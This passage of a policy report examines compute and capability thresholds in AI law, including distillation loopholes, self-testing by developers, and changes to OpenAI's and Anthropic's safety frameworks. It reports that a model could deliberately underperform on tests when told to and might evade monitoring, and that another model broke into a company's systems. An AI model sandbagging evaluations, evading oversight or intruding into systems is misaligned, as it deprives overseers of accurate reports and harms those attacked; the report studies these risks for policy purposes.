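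The European Commission counts the computation used to generate synthetic data that are not publicly accessible, including data the developer throws away. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. The Commission leaves out the computation used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell those data apart from other public text.

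The same data can therefore add to one model's total and not to another's. Suppose two companies each pre-train a model with 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations on identical data. The first used another quarter of that amount to generate the data privately, which brings its total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, above the EU threshold. The second got the data from a public collection, so its total stays below the threshold. To avoid treating companies differently based on where they got their data, Erben and colleagues recommended leaving reusable synthetic data out of the count altogether. They acknowledged that this is hard to reconcile with recital 111, which includes synthetic data generation in the count.

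The Commission does not require developers to count the computation used to train reward models, which grade another model's answers during reinforcement learning. This is a smaller gap in the count, but reward models can matter a great deal for capability because their quality affects what the other model learns. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

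Including every such step would not always change the total noticeably. Erben and colleagues calculated that teaching Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI, to prefer better answers took about 5 × 10²⁰ operations, compared with about 4 × 10²⁵ for the original model. This stage raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2 but added only about 0.001% to the total.

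The Commission also leaves out compute used for failed experiments and for research that helps only through what the developer's staff learn from it. This seems sensible, since otherwise each new model's count would include everything its developer had ever tried. But it means that a company can use a lot of compute to find a more efficient method and declare only the smaller run that results.

### A student model and its teacher

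Distillation can create a much larger gap. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher". The student learns more from the teacher than from ordinary text because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next word, while the text shows only which word came next. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 per cent fewer parameters and 3 per cent of the training compute, according to Epoch AI. Leading developers now distil models routinely because small models are faster and cheaper to run.

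Suppose a developer trains a teacher with 5 × 10²⁵ operations and then a student with 5 × 10²⁴. Under a narrow definition, only the student's own training counts, and the total is half the EU threshold. A broad definition adds the teacher's training:

5 × 10²⁴ + 5 × 10²⁵ = 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The student is now at more than five times the threshold, although nothing about it has changed.

A regulator must also decide whether to count the compute used to run the teacher model during distillation. Suppose the teacher has ten times as many parameters as the student and processes every token on which the student trains. Running a model takes about a third as many operations per parameter per token as training it, so running the teacher takes about 3.3 (10 × 1/3) times the student's training compute. Counting it adds about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations to the total.

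**The same student model under four definitions**

| What the regulator counts | Total | Compared with the EU threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The student's training | 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | Half |
| The student's training and running the teacher | 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 2 times |
| The student's training and the teacher's training | 5.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 5.5 times |
| All three | 7.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP | About 7 times |

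The Commission explicitly excludes the compute used to train the teacher. It does not mention the compute used to run the teacher, but its general rule and its treatment of private synthetic data both suggest that this counts. If so, the student exceeds the EU threshold once the teacher has processed about 30 per cent of the tokens. Erben and colleagues would also count running the teacher, although they list distillation among the problems that still need a better answer. The student stays below the American threshold of 10²⁶ under all four definitions.

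Under the broad definition, if the developer distils twenty students from one teacher, the full 5 × 10²⁵ counts towards each one, so even a tiny model for mobile phones would be presumed to pose a systemic risk. Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would avoid this, but then a model's legal status would depend on how many other students the developer had made. Each of five students would have a total of 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold, while each of twenty would have 7.5 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

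Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, recommend that regulators correct for reuse by allowing for a compute saving of up to about 10 times when a developer has distilled a model or otherwise trained it with the help of an existing one. The full correction raises the student's 5 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁵, the same as its teacher's. A correction of less than 2 times leaves the student below the EU threshold, so the outcome depends on a factor that nobody has measured well. Pistillo and Villalobos say their estimates come from experiments designed for other purposes. DistilBERT's 3 per cent would imply a saving of more than 30 times, though for a slightly weaker model.

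New York's legislature tried a simpler solution. The RAISE Act, as Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, covered models above 10²⁶ operations and also models distilled from them, if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. The law defined distillation as using a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar or equivalent capabilities (Skadden, *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law*, 2026). Coverage of the smaller model depended on the larger model it was distilled from, so nobody had to add the computation for the two together.

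This clause would not have covered the student in the example, because its teacher was trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Even with a larger teacher, the student might have cost less than the clause's $5 million minimum. Erben and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million, which puts the student's own training at about $3.5 million. They also cite an estimate that computation becomes about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so the minimum would have exempted larger students every year.

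New York's amended RAISE Act has no distillation clause, Cooley reports. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law does not take effect until January 2027, so the original clause will never apply to anyone.

### Building on an existing model

Developers often start from an existing model because its parameters already contain most of what the new one needs. If a developer keeps working on its own model, the European Commission treats all work after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the same model. Each update therefore adds to the compute total, and the developer has to check whether the total has passed the threshold.

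If a developer combines several models, the Commission adds up their training compute, so ten models trained with 10²⁵ operations each would count as 10²⁶. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten if the developer combined them into a mixture-of-experts model, because capability doesn't grow in proportion to the number of models combined. They admitted that this rule could hide compute, but saw no evidence that developers would widely use it to stay below a threshold. They did not say the same of distillation or other methods.

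A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. The AI Act places its duties on a model's "provider", and the European Commission normally treats the modifying company as the provider of the new version only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, it uses one third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* says companies will meet this test only in exceptional circumstances, which protects the many small firms that adapt large models for their customers.

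The Commission made the test relative to the original model's training compute because a given amount of new data takes more computation to learn from in a large model than in a small one. Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold for modifying it is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. A company could use 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations to modify that model without becoming its provider under the one-third test, while a company that used the same amount to train a model from scratch would have all the duties for systemic risk.

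It can also be unclear who is responsible when the original model is below the threshold. Suppose a company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations to another developer's model of 8 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ exceeds the threshold, but the addition is less than one third of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the test. The original developer never trained a model above the threshold. The Commission can still disregard the fraction, because the deciding factor is whether the modification significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

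Such changes can take far less than a third of the original compute. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes institutions whose fine-tuning quickly had a material effect on a model's capabilities while staying well below that level. In one experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, fine-tuning with about 2 per cent of the original compute raised a small model's score on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent. Pistillo and Villalobos found a statistically significant gain in general performance, of about 2 per cent, once fine-tuning reached 14.4 per cent of the original compute. They wanted the United States to count fine-tuning above 15 per cent. One third may therefore be a reasonable threshold for detecting a change in a model's overall strength, but it is much too high for detecting a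 specific dangerous skill.

California's definition contains no such fraction. Read literally, it could classify a small company as a frontier developer for lightly fine-tuning an open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, because the original training run counts towards the total.

### Computation at the time of use

The last issue Epoch AI raises is that a released model's abilities depend on more than its training. A user can let the model reason for longer, have it try a problem many times and keep the best answer, or connect it to a web browser and programming tools. All of this happens during inference, the computation a model performs when someone uses it.

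Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute can replace about 99 per cent of the training compute for a given level of performance, and that a still larger increase can replace 99.9 per cent or more in mathematics and programming. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of the EU AI Act, the revoked American order and Britain's voluntary code sets duties based on inference. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that normally takes 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ in a system that does more computation for each answer.

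Erben and colleagues accept that inference compute matters but consider it outside the scope of thresholds for developers, because the customer often decides how much to use. They would count it when it is used in training, as in AlphaGo Zero's search.

A regulator could not simply add inference to the training total. A model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 2 × 10¹⁴ operations to generate an answer of 1,000 tokens. If it generates a billion such answers a day, it uses 2 × 10²³ operations daily and passes 10²⁵ in 50 days. Its total would measure its popularity rather than its danger. Computation per task would be a better measure, but a regulator would have to choose which tasks to count and how much computation to assume for each. A wealthy company or a government might use thousands of times more computation on a single problem than an ordinary user would.

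### Checking a declared count

Even when the definition is settled, developers estimate their own compute, as banks do their own risk. The European Commission lets providers choose how to estimate their training compute, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30 per cent. A provider that declares 7.7 × 10²⁴ operations may therefore have used 10²⁵.

Erben and colleagues wanted developers to report two compute estimates, one based on the hardware and one on the model's design. Across 23 estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. Suppose a developer's estimates differ by that factor, at 8.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.19 × 10²⁵. If the developer could choose between them, it could report the first and stay below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. Erben and colleagues would use the geometric mean (the square root of their product), which is just above the threshold.

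A regulator could also compare the declared figure with the energy a data centre used or with a cloud company's records. Cloud companies already collect much of this information for billing. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, where the Commission has limited power to demand records, and some developers own the data centres they use. Hardware records also show how much computation was done but not its purpose. Each exception in the definition makes the total harder to check because an inspector has to separate work that counts from work that doesn't.

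Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This could reveal a false declaration, but it would also flag honest developers who used a better algorithm or a good teacher model.

The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026 (Mayer Brown, *EU AI Act News*, 2026). Before then, its AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office expected to continue these discussions and to use formal powers when they failed. A disagreement over a compute count could therefore be settled privately, without anyone outside the discussions learning of it.

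### Whether developers have avoided the thresholds

If developers were keeping models just below a threshold, models should cluster there, as Japanese cars did at the weight steps. Public data on AI models are too sparse and imprecise to show such a cluster. Ito and Sallee had more than 1,000 precisely weighed variants a year, whereas only about 30 known models were above 10²⁵ in April 2025, and outside estimates of training compute can be wrong by a factor of two. A tight cluster at 9 × 10²⁴ would appear in such estimates as a scatter from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 1.8 × 10²⁵.

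The fact that a model falls below the threshold is also weak evidence, by itself, that its developer was trying to avoid regulation. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. The 6ND formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek released the model in December 2024, before the EU's duties applied, and American export controls had restricted the company's access to advanced chips, so it had good reason to limit its use of compute whatever European law required.

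Developers' public statements are just as hard to interpret. According to 机器之心, Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 Claude models used less than 10²⁶ operations. That is consistent with avoiding the American threshold, but also with having found ways to train with less compute. Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10²⁵, which a company trying to keep its models unregulated would be unlikely to do. Its largest models probably exceed 10²⁶, so keeping the others below that level would spare it only some of its legal duties.

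Developers disclose less about training compute than they once did, which makes avoidance harder to detect. But the secrecy began before the thresholds. OpenAI published the training compute of GPT-3 in 2020 but, citing competition and safety, withheld that of GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months before President Biden's order introduced the first threshold. Meta, however, published enough about Llama 3.1 in July 2024 for anyone to calculate its total. Erben and colleagues say it is unusual for developers to report training compute, and competition alone could explain that.

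The policy writer Dean Ball argues that compute thresholds give companies one more reason to pursue efficiency they already want because it makes training cheaper. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, similarly objects that the threshold "incentivizes providers to optimize models to fall under" it without necessarily making them less dangerous. Erben and colleagues reply, in effect, as Heim and Koessler did, that cutting training compute still reduces capability. They add that companies have generally used efficiency gains to train larger models rather than to reduce spending.

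Erben and colleagues are right about a developer that changes only the size of its training run. Ball's argument is stronger when a developer can replace computation that counts toward the threshold with computation that doesn't, such as training a teacher model or longer reasoning after release, because the developer then gives up much less capability. The Commission has limited this substitution by counting the computation used to generate private synthetic data, but the definition in California and New York doesn't mention synthetic data.

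The incentive also depends on how far a planned model is from the threshold. A company planning a run of 10²⁷ operations would have to cut it a hundredfold to get below 10²⁵, and no saving on paperwork would justify that. A company planning 1.2 × 10²⁵ would have to cut less than a fifth. At the 2024 price of about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations, its run would cost about $8 million, so the cost of testing and documentation could well affect its decision. Avoidance is therefore most likely among smaller developers and for large developers' smaller models.

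The available evidence is not enough to distinguish avoidance from ordinary cost-cutting. Distillation, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all save money or improve models, and developers would use them even without a threshold. The AI Office is better placed than outside researchers to find out. Developers have to notify it only about models expected to exceed the threshold, but they must also document the training compute of general-purpose models below it and provide the figure on request, unless the model qualifies for the free and open-source exemption. With those figures, the office could look for a cluster of closed models just below 10²⁵. If the EU later changed the threshold and the cluster moved with it, as happened in Japan, cost-cutting would no longer be a plausible explanation.

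## How capability thresholds weaken when developers test their own models

Lawmakers could avoid the problems of counting compute by using a capability threshold, which depends on what a finished model can do in tests. If a developer trains a small model on a larger one's answers, the small model's test scores rise whether or not anyone counts the compute used to train the larger one. The threshold also keeps marking the same level of capability as algorithms improve. For example, a law covering any model that can guide a novice through making a known pathogen would apply to such a model whether it took 10²⁴ or 10²⁶ operations to train, and would exclude a huge model that never learned any virology.

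It is hard to measure whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because nobody can safely watch novices try to make a weapon with its help. Someone has to infer the danger from tests, and at present that is mostly the developer, which chooses the tests, runs them and interprets the results, much as banks estimate the risk of their own loans. The leading developers set out their thresholds in voluntary safety frameworks, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, have served as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the EU.

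### From a danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development. OpenAI applied the High threshold for biological and chemical weapons to GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and had to use its judgement at every step.

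OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model High if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, as quoted in ailabwatch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could do with the tools of 2021. Keeping that date fixed captures the total help models provide, which could grow large even if each new model added little to the one before it. But OpenAI still has to decide how much help is meaningful.

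OpenAI then chooses tests, assuming that one of the main obstacles for a novice is practical laboratory skill, especially skill that people learn by doing and rarely write down. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes four tests of this skill, most of which involve working out why an experiment failed. If novices usually fail for another reason, such as being unable to get materials, a high score is weak evidence of danger.

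OpenAI based its pass marks on experts' results. On 322 virology questions, 36 virologists averaged 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI set the mark at 31 per cent, roughly the level the best fifth of them reached. Only 12 experts took another test, so its mark depends on how two or three people did. The marks also require a model to beat most experts, though it might be useful to a novice without doing so.

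Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, which lowers their test scores without removing the knowledge. OpenAI therefore reports each score from its tests of Astra twice, the second time counting every refusal as a correct answer.

**GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's four tests for the High biological threshold**

| Test | Pass mark | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
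| Virology troubleshooting, 322 questions | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols, 108 questions | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Unwritten laboratory knowledge, 60 questions | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols, 156 questions | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passes two tests on its unadjusted scores and three on its adjusted scores. The difference comes from 16 questions about unwritten laboratory knowledge that it declined to answer in full.

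No formula turns these results into a decision. As a precaution, OpenAI treated Astra as High, but it said further laboratory studies might change that conclusion.

The pass marks for the Critical threshold, which concerns new and more dangerous threats, are even less firm. In one test, models predict how well altered versions of a virus shell will assemble. Astra's predictions had a correlation of 0.528 with the laboratory results, below OpenAI's preliminary pass mark of 0.600. Astra would have passed if the mark had been 0.5. For the other three tests, OpenAI surveyed 14 outside experts and wrote that setting a mark was difficult in each case. Astra fell short on all three.

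### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops being useful for comparing models once the best ones get nearly everything right, which researchers call saturation. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025) counts a benchmark as saturated when the three most capable models are within one percentage point of its maximum. A developer can still use such a test to show that a model has passed a threshold, but no longer to show that it is below the next one.

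Within a few generations, OpenAI's models were scoring at or near the maximum on its cybersecurity tests. On ExploitBench, a public benchmark built from 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser, Astra scored 100 per cent even at the lowest effort setting OpenAI tried. It may have done so partly by remembering published flaws. In one task, Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different published one and used that. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a replacement test built from 20 newer flaws, made public between June and August 2026. Astra again did much better than its predecessor. Memory should not affect results on the new test until developers train a model on text that discusses those flaws.

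In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. It relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff because most of the tests for automated AI research were saturated, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A sample that small can't settle much, because even if 16 randomly chosen employees all answered no, about a sixth of their colleagues could still disagree.

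Benzinga (2026) reports that by August, Anthropic still did not believe AI was doubling the speed of its research, but was less confident of this because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. A similar shift has happened in biology. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment, found that Anthropic's case for placing a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, below the threshold for novel weapons depended mostly on people probing the model by hand.

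Saturation can cause either over-capture or under-capture. Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because, it later explained, it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to develop weapons. OpenAI reasoned the same way about Astra's hacking skills in August 2026. If a developer has to apply safeguards whenever it can't show that a model is below the threshold, uninformative tests lead to over-capture, which costs money but is fairly safe. If the developer may rely on its staff's opinions instead, uninformative tests can lead to under-capture.

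### How hard the tester tries

A model's score also depends on elicitation, the prompts, tools and repeated attempts that testers use to bring out its abilities. Suppose a model can break into a test system in 20 per cent of attempts. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose a model has a 20 per cent chance of completing a task on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once is about 67 per cent with five attempts and almost 99 per cent with twenty. If the threshold is 50 per cent, the model falls below it when the developer allows one attempt and above it when the developer allows five. ExploitBench gives full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts succeeds completely, but a determined attacker could make thousands. OpenAI calls its results a lower bound and warns that further training, longer runs or better tools could reveal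 greater capability.

Developers sometimes do too little to draw out their models' capabilities in tests. In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its own framework and found that some tests lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. It thought the risk of having seriously underestimated its models was low. To avoid rushed testing, it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six. But models keep improving between assessments. If effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year, as in the earlier drift model, it grows about 1.9-fold in three months and 3.7-fold in six.

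The same revision removed two numbers that had limited Anthropic's discretion. The company had specified that testers should use 1 per cent of compute for elicitation, and that a model should keep a safety margin of a factor of six in effective compute below the next threshold. Anthropic replaced both with general requirements, explaining that specific methods go out of date and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence.

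Outside testers make different choices too. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, left refused questions out when it scored an early version of Astra on the virology questions, so its figure was 57.8 per cent. OpenAI's two figures were 55.8 and 63.1 per cent. All three are far above the 31 per cent mark, so the choice doesn't matter here.

A developer can get a low score without falsifying anything by giving up early on getting the model's best performance. Hobbhahn and colleagues think this is unlikely on question-and-answer tests with a prescribed procedure, but easier on tests where the model works as an agent with tools. They also expect concern for reputation to deter developers, because a low score makes a model look weak to customers. That argument is persuasive for mathematics and programming, but it hardly applies to biological weapons, because a developer loses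 no sales by reporting that its model is bad at making them.

### Models that recognise a test

Even a thorough tester may get a misleading result if a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. OpenAI lists awareness of being tested among the limitations of its work on Astra's behaviour. To find out whether Astra could hide its abilities, researchers told it to do badly on purpose, and it was able to. OpenAI concluded that its monitoring would probably not reliably catch a model that tried this covertly. The experiment does not show whether Astra would do this without being told to. Britain's AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether it does so in practice.

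This resembles the gap between European cars' fuel use in the laboratory and on the road. But carmakers prepared their cars for the test, whereas an AI developer may not know that its model behaves differently when tested. Neither a stricter pass mark nor punishing the developer would help. OpenAI's partial answer is to make tests more like real work. It checked Astra's conduct in a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

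### Rewriting the threshold

A developer that controls its own framework can also change what counts as crossing a threshold. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) logs every version since 2023, so the changes are unusually easy to trace.

**Main changes to the thresholds in Anthropic's policy**

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Defines levels of capability, each with required safeguards |
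| 2.0 | October 2024 | A model's ability to copy itself and operate alone leads to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards; adds a threshold for AI research |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits that threshold in two: automating entry-level research, and dramatically accelerating AI progress |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Removes the unilateral commitment to pause |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Specifies that a "doubling" refers to progress in AI capabilities, not to researchers' productivity |
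| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again |

The threshold for AI research has moved a long way. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not automate entry-level research, but wrote that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective assessments than it would like. Version 3.0 came out two weeks later. The current policy has no entry-level threshold. A model now crosses the line if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles and automation is a plausible cause. If compute and algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubled progress means fitting two such years into one:

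9 × 9 = 81-fold growth in a year

The July revision addressed a harder case. Suppose AI progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, but the tools keep it at ninefold. They have doubled the pace, since threefold growth takes two years to reach ninefold. But the model hasn't crossed the threshold, because Anthropic also requires progress to be twice the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend will probably continue as before, while the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration. This is coherent, but AI research could depend heavily on models without meeting the doubling test. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

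The larger change in version 3.0 concerned what happens after a model crosses a threshold. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the original policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fell behind. Anthropic now separates what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following the recommendations if other developers don't.

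Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If a careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the strongest models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post published alongside the official announcement, adds that earlier versions of the policy had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if rivals did not make similar ones.

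Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders who follow the subject closely think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider such promises from any laboratory worthless. They also ask why any other company should commit itself if Anthropic can't. Anthropic concedes that the situation it fears, in which its own pause would make the world less safe, had not yet arisen, so it gave up the commitment before finding out whether keeping it would do harm. Still, a promise that a company expects to break is a weak safeguard, and the new policy at least requires regular public reports on risk.

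Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The first is when Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the AI research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. This promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, and Anthropic's own precautions are worse. Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, although Anthropic says it would still strongly consider pausing.

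OpenAI had introduced a similar exception in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk", but would now consider releasing one with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar model. Experts disagreed about the revised policy, and some praised OpenAI for publishing it at all. Exceptions like these mean that one company's reckless release can lead several others to relax their own limits.

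A voluntary threshold can still lead a developer to limit its own work. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical in cybersecurity. That threshold covers models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week halt to some of the company's training and a longer hold on its largest planned run. The threshold was not the only reason for these measures, because OpenAI was also responding to an earlier incident in which another of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

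OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and released Astra two days later with extra safeguards. By then it was already rewriting the framework because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), models were approaching or reaching thresholds that the company had mostly imagined in 2023.

Outsiders can't tell from the timing of a change alone whether a developer rewrote a threshold to escape it, because companies learn most about a definition's faults when a model is close to meeting it, which is also when they gain most from loosening it. Outsiders could judge better if the developer applied both the old and new wording to the same model and published both results.

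### A benchmark score as a legal line

A legislature could write a test score into law so that developers no longer define the threshold themselves. Under the EU AI Act, benchmarks are already expected to supplement the compute threshold and to be strong predictors of a model's capabilities and risks. In October 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published six outside studies on how to classify models, including the proposal by Hobbhahn and colleagues.

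They start from the observation that models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. A statistical method called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the variation between models. Using more than 30 models and four benchmarks, they obtained a weight for each benchmark:

| Benchmark | Subject | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Broad knowledge, by multiple choice | 2.60 |
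| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 3.27 |
| MATH level 5 | Hard mathematics | 2.30 |
| HumanEval | Programming exercises | 1.98 |

To score a model, the tester writes each result as a fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by its weight, adds up the four products and subtracts 5.25. The regulator would pick a reference model and use its score as the threshold. In Hobbhahn and colleagues' example, the reference model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, which scores 0.99.

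Suppose a model gets 70 per cent on MMLU-Pro, 50 on GPQA Diamond, 55 on the mathematics benchmark and 90 on HumanEval. Its overall score is about 1.25, so it counts as having high-impact capabilities. If its developer made it do nine percentage points worse on GPQA Diamond, the overall score would fall to 0.96, below the threshold. To save small developers the cost of testing, the proposal also exempts any model that gets less than 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro, with illustrative cut-offs for two other benchmarks as well. The developer could therefore exempt the model by lowering its MMLU-Pro result by just over five points, even though its overall score would still be above the threshold.

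Hobbhahn and colleagues expect some developers to try this. They would ban training on the test questions to raise or lower scores, and they suggest enforcing the ban with statistical checks and whistleblower reports. If the regulator got a substantially better result than the developer with the same method, the regulator's result would count. The regulator could also keep some questions secret, but developers couldn't check their own models against those questions, which would reduce the predictability that makes a numerical threshold attractive.

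A fixed score also becomes outdated when a law aims to single out the most advanced models, as the EU's does. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a threshold set at its level would cover more models every year, including many that are no longer among the most advanced. The benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. Hobbhahn and colleagues thought it plausible that HumanEval was already saturated in May 2025, and the formula can't separate models once they get perfect results on all four benchmarks, which gives a score of only 4.90. They recommend revising the benchmarks, the threshold and the test procedures every six months.

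General ability is too loose a measure for the American laws, which are concerned with absolute harm. Hobbhahn and colleagues note that programming benchmarks would be useless for assessing biological skills. They also leave open whether their method is suitable for deciding which models pose systemic risk. Another of the six studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining a capability trigger with safety benchmarks, but those benchmarks are still being developed.

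A benchmark score could therefore work as a presumption that the developer or the regulator can challenge with other evidence, as the EU's compute threshold does now. It would make a poor final test, because a few points on one benchmark would decide a company's obligations, and the company would often run the benchmark itself.

### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Outside evaluators with access to a developer's models and internal evidence can catch some of these problems. SecureBio tested a version of Astra without its usual refusals, which an ordinary customer could not have done. METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report, with access to unpublished material. It found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey response as a negative one. It also criticised the survey's size and framing, and noted that AI could speed up research considerably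 before automating it fully.

METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. METR still agreed with the claim because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including METR's own tests. A reviewer with less access might have accepted the correct conclusion without noticing how weak the argument for it was. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report in response.

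Anthropic's policy now sets terms for such reviews. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, must approve them. They see a report with almost nothing removed and may publish their criticisms, though not confidential details. They can't stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate.

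Testers need enough time as well as access. Britain's AI Security Institute could not finish testing how well monitoring works when Astra acts as an agent, and it warned that limited testing time had made its analysis less thorough.

Unless the trust asks for one, Anthropic must commission a full outside review only if a report both covers a model that crosses the AI research threshold and omits information readers need to judge the risk. Anthropic decides whether the model has crossed that threshold, so if it wrongly decides that the model has not, it would also no longer be required to have anyone check.

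## Giving an agency the power to change the number

A developer that writes its own threshold can change it within weeks, but a number in a statute normally stays until the legislature passes another statute. Delegated updating removes the need for a new statute by letting an agency change the number while the legislature keeps control of the rule. The EU gave the European Commission this power over its compute threshold in 2024, but the Commission had not used it by late November 2026.

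### How the EU can change its threshold

Article 51(3) of the AI Act gives the European Commission this power. According to *Article 51*, the Commission's online copy of the provision, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts let the Commission change or add to the less essential parts of an EU law. Under this power, it can raise or lower the 10²⁵ threshold or add benchmarks, but it can't change what developers must do once they cross the threshold.

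The European Commission's *Article 97* sets out the procedure. The Commission drafts the act and must consult experts designated by the member states, though the experts have no vote. It normally also publishes the draft for four weeks of public comment. After adopting the act, the Commission notifies the European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. Either can stop the act by objecting within three months, and either can extend that period by three more. If neither objects, the new number becomes law.

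An objection is hard to organise because, under the EU treaties, it needs a majority of all members of Parliament, now 361 of 720, or at least 20 of the 27 governments, representing 65 per cent of the EU's population. France and Germany could not block a new number by themselves. Parliament and the Council can't amend the number and can only accept or reject the whole act.

The procedure takes about four to seven months from published draft to new law. If training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, the largest run grows by a factor of 1.7 to 2.4 in that time, so the Commission would have to set the threshold based on where it expects the frontier to be when the act takes effect.

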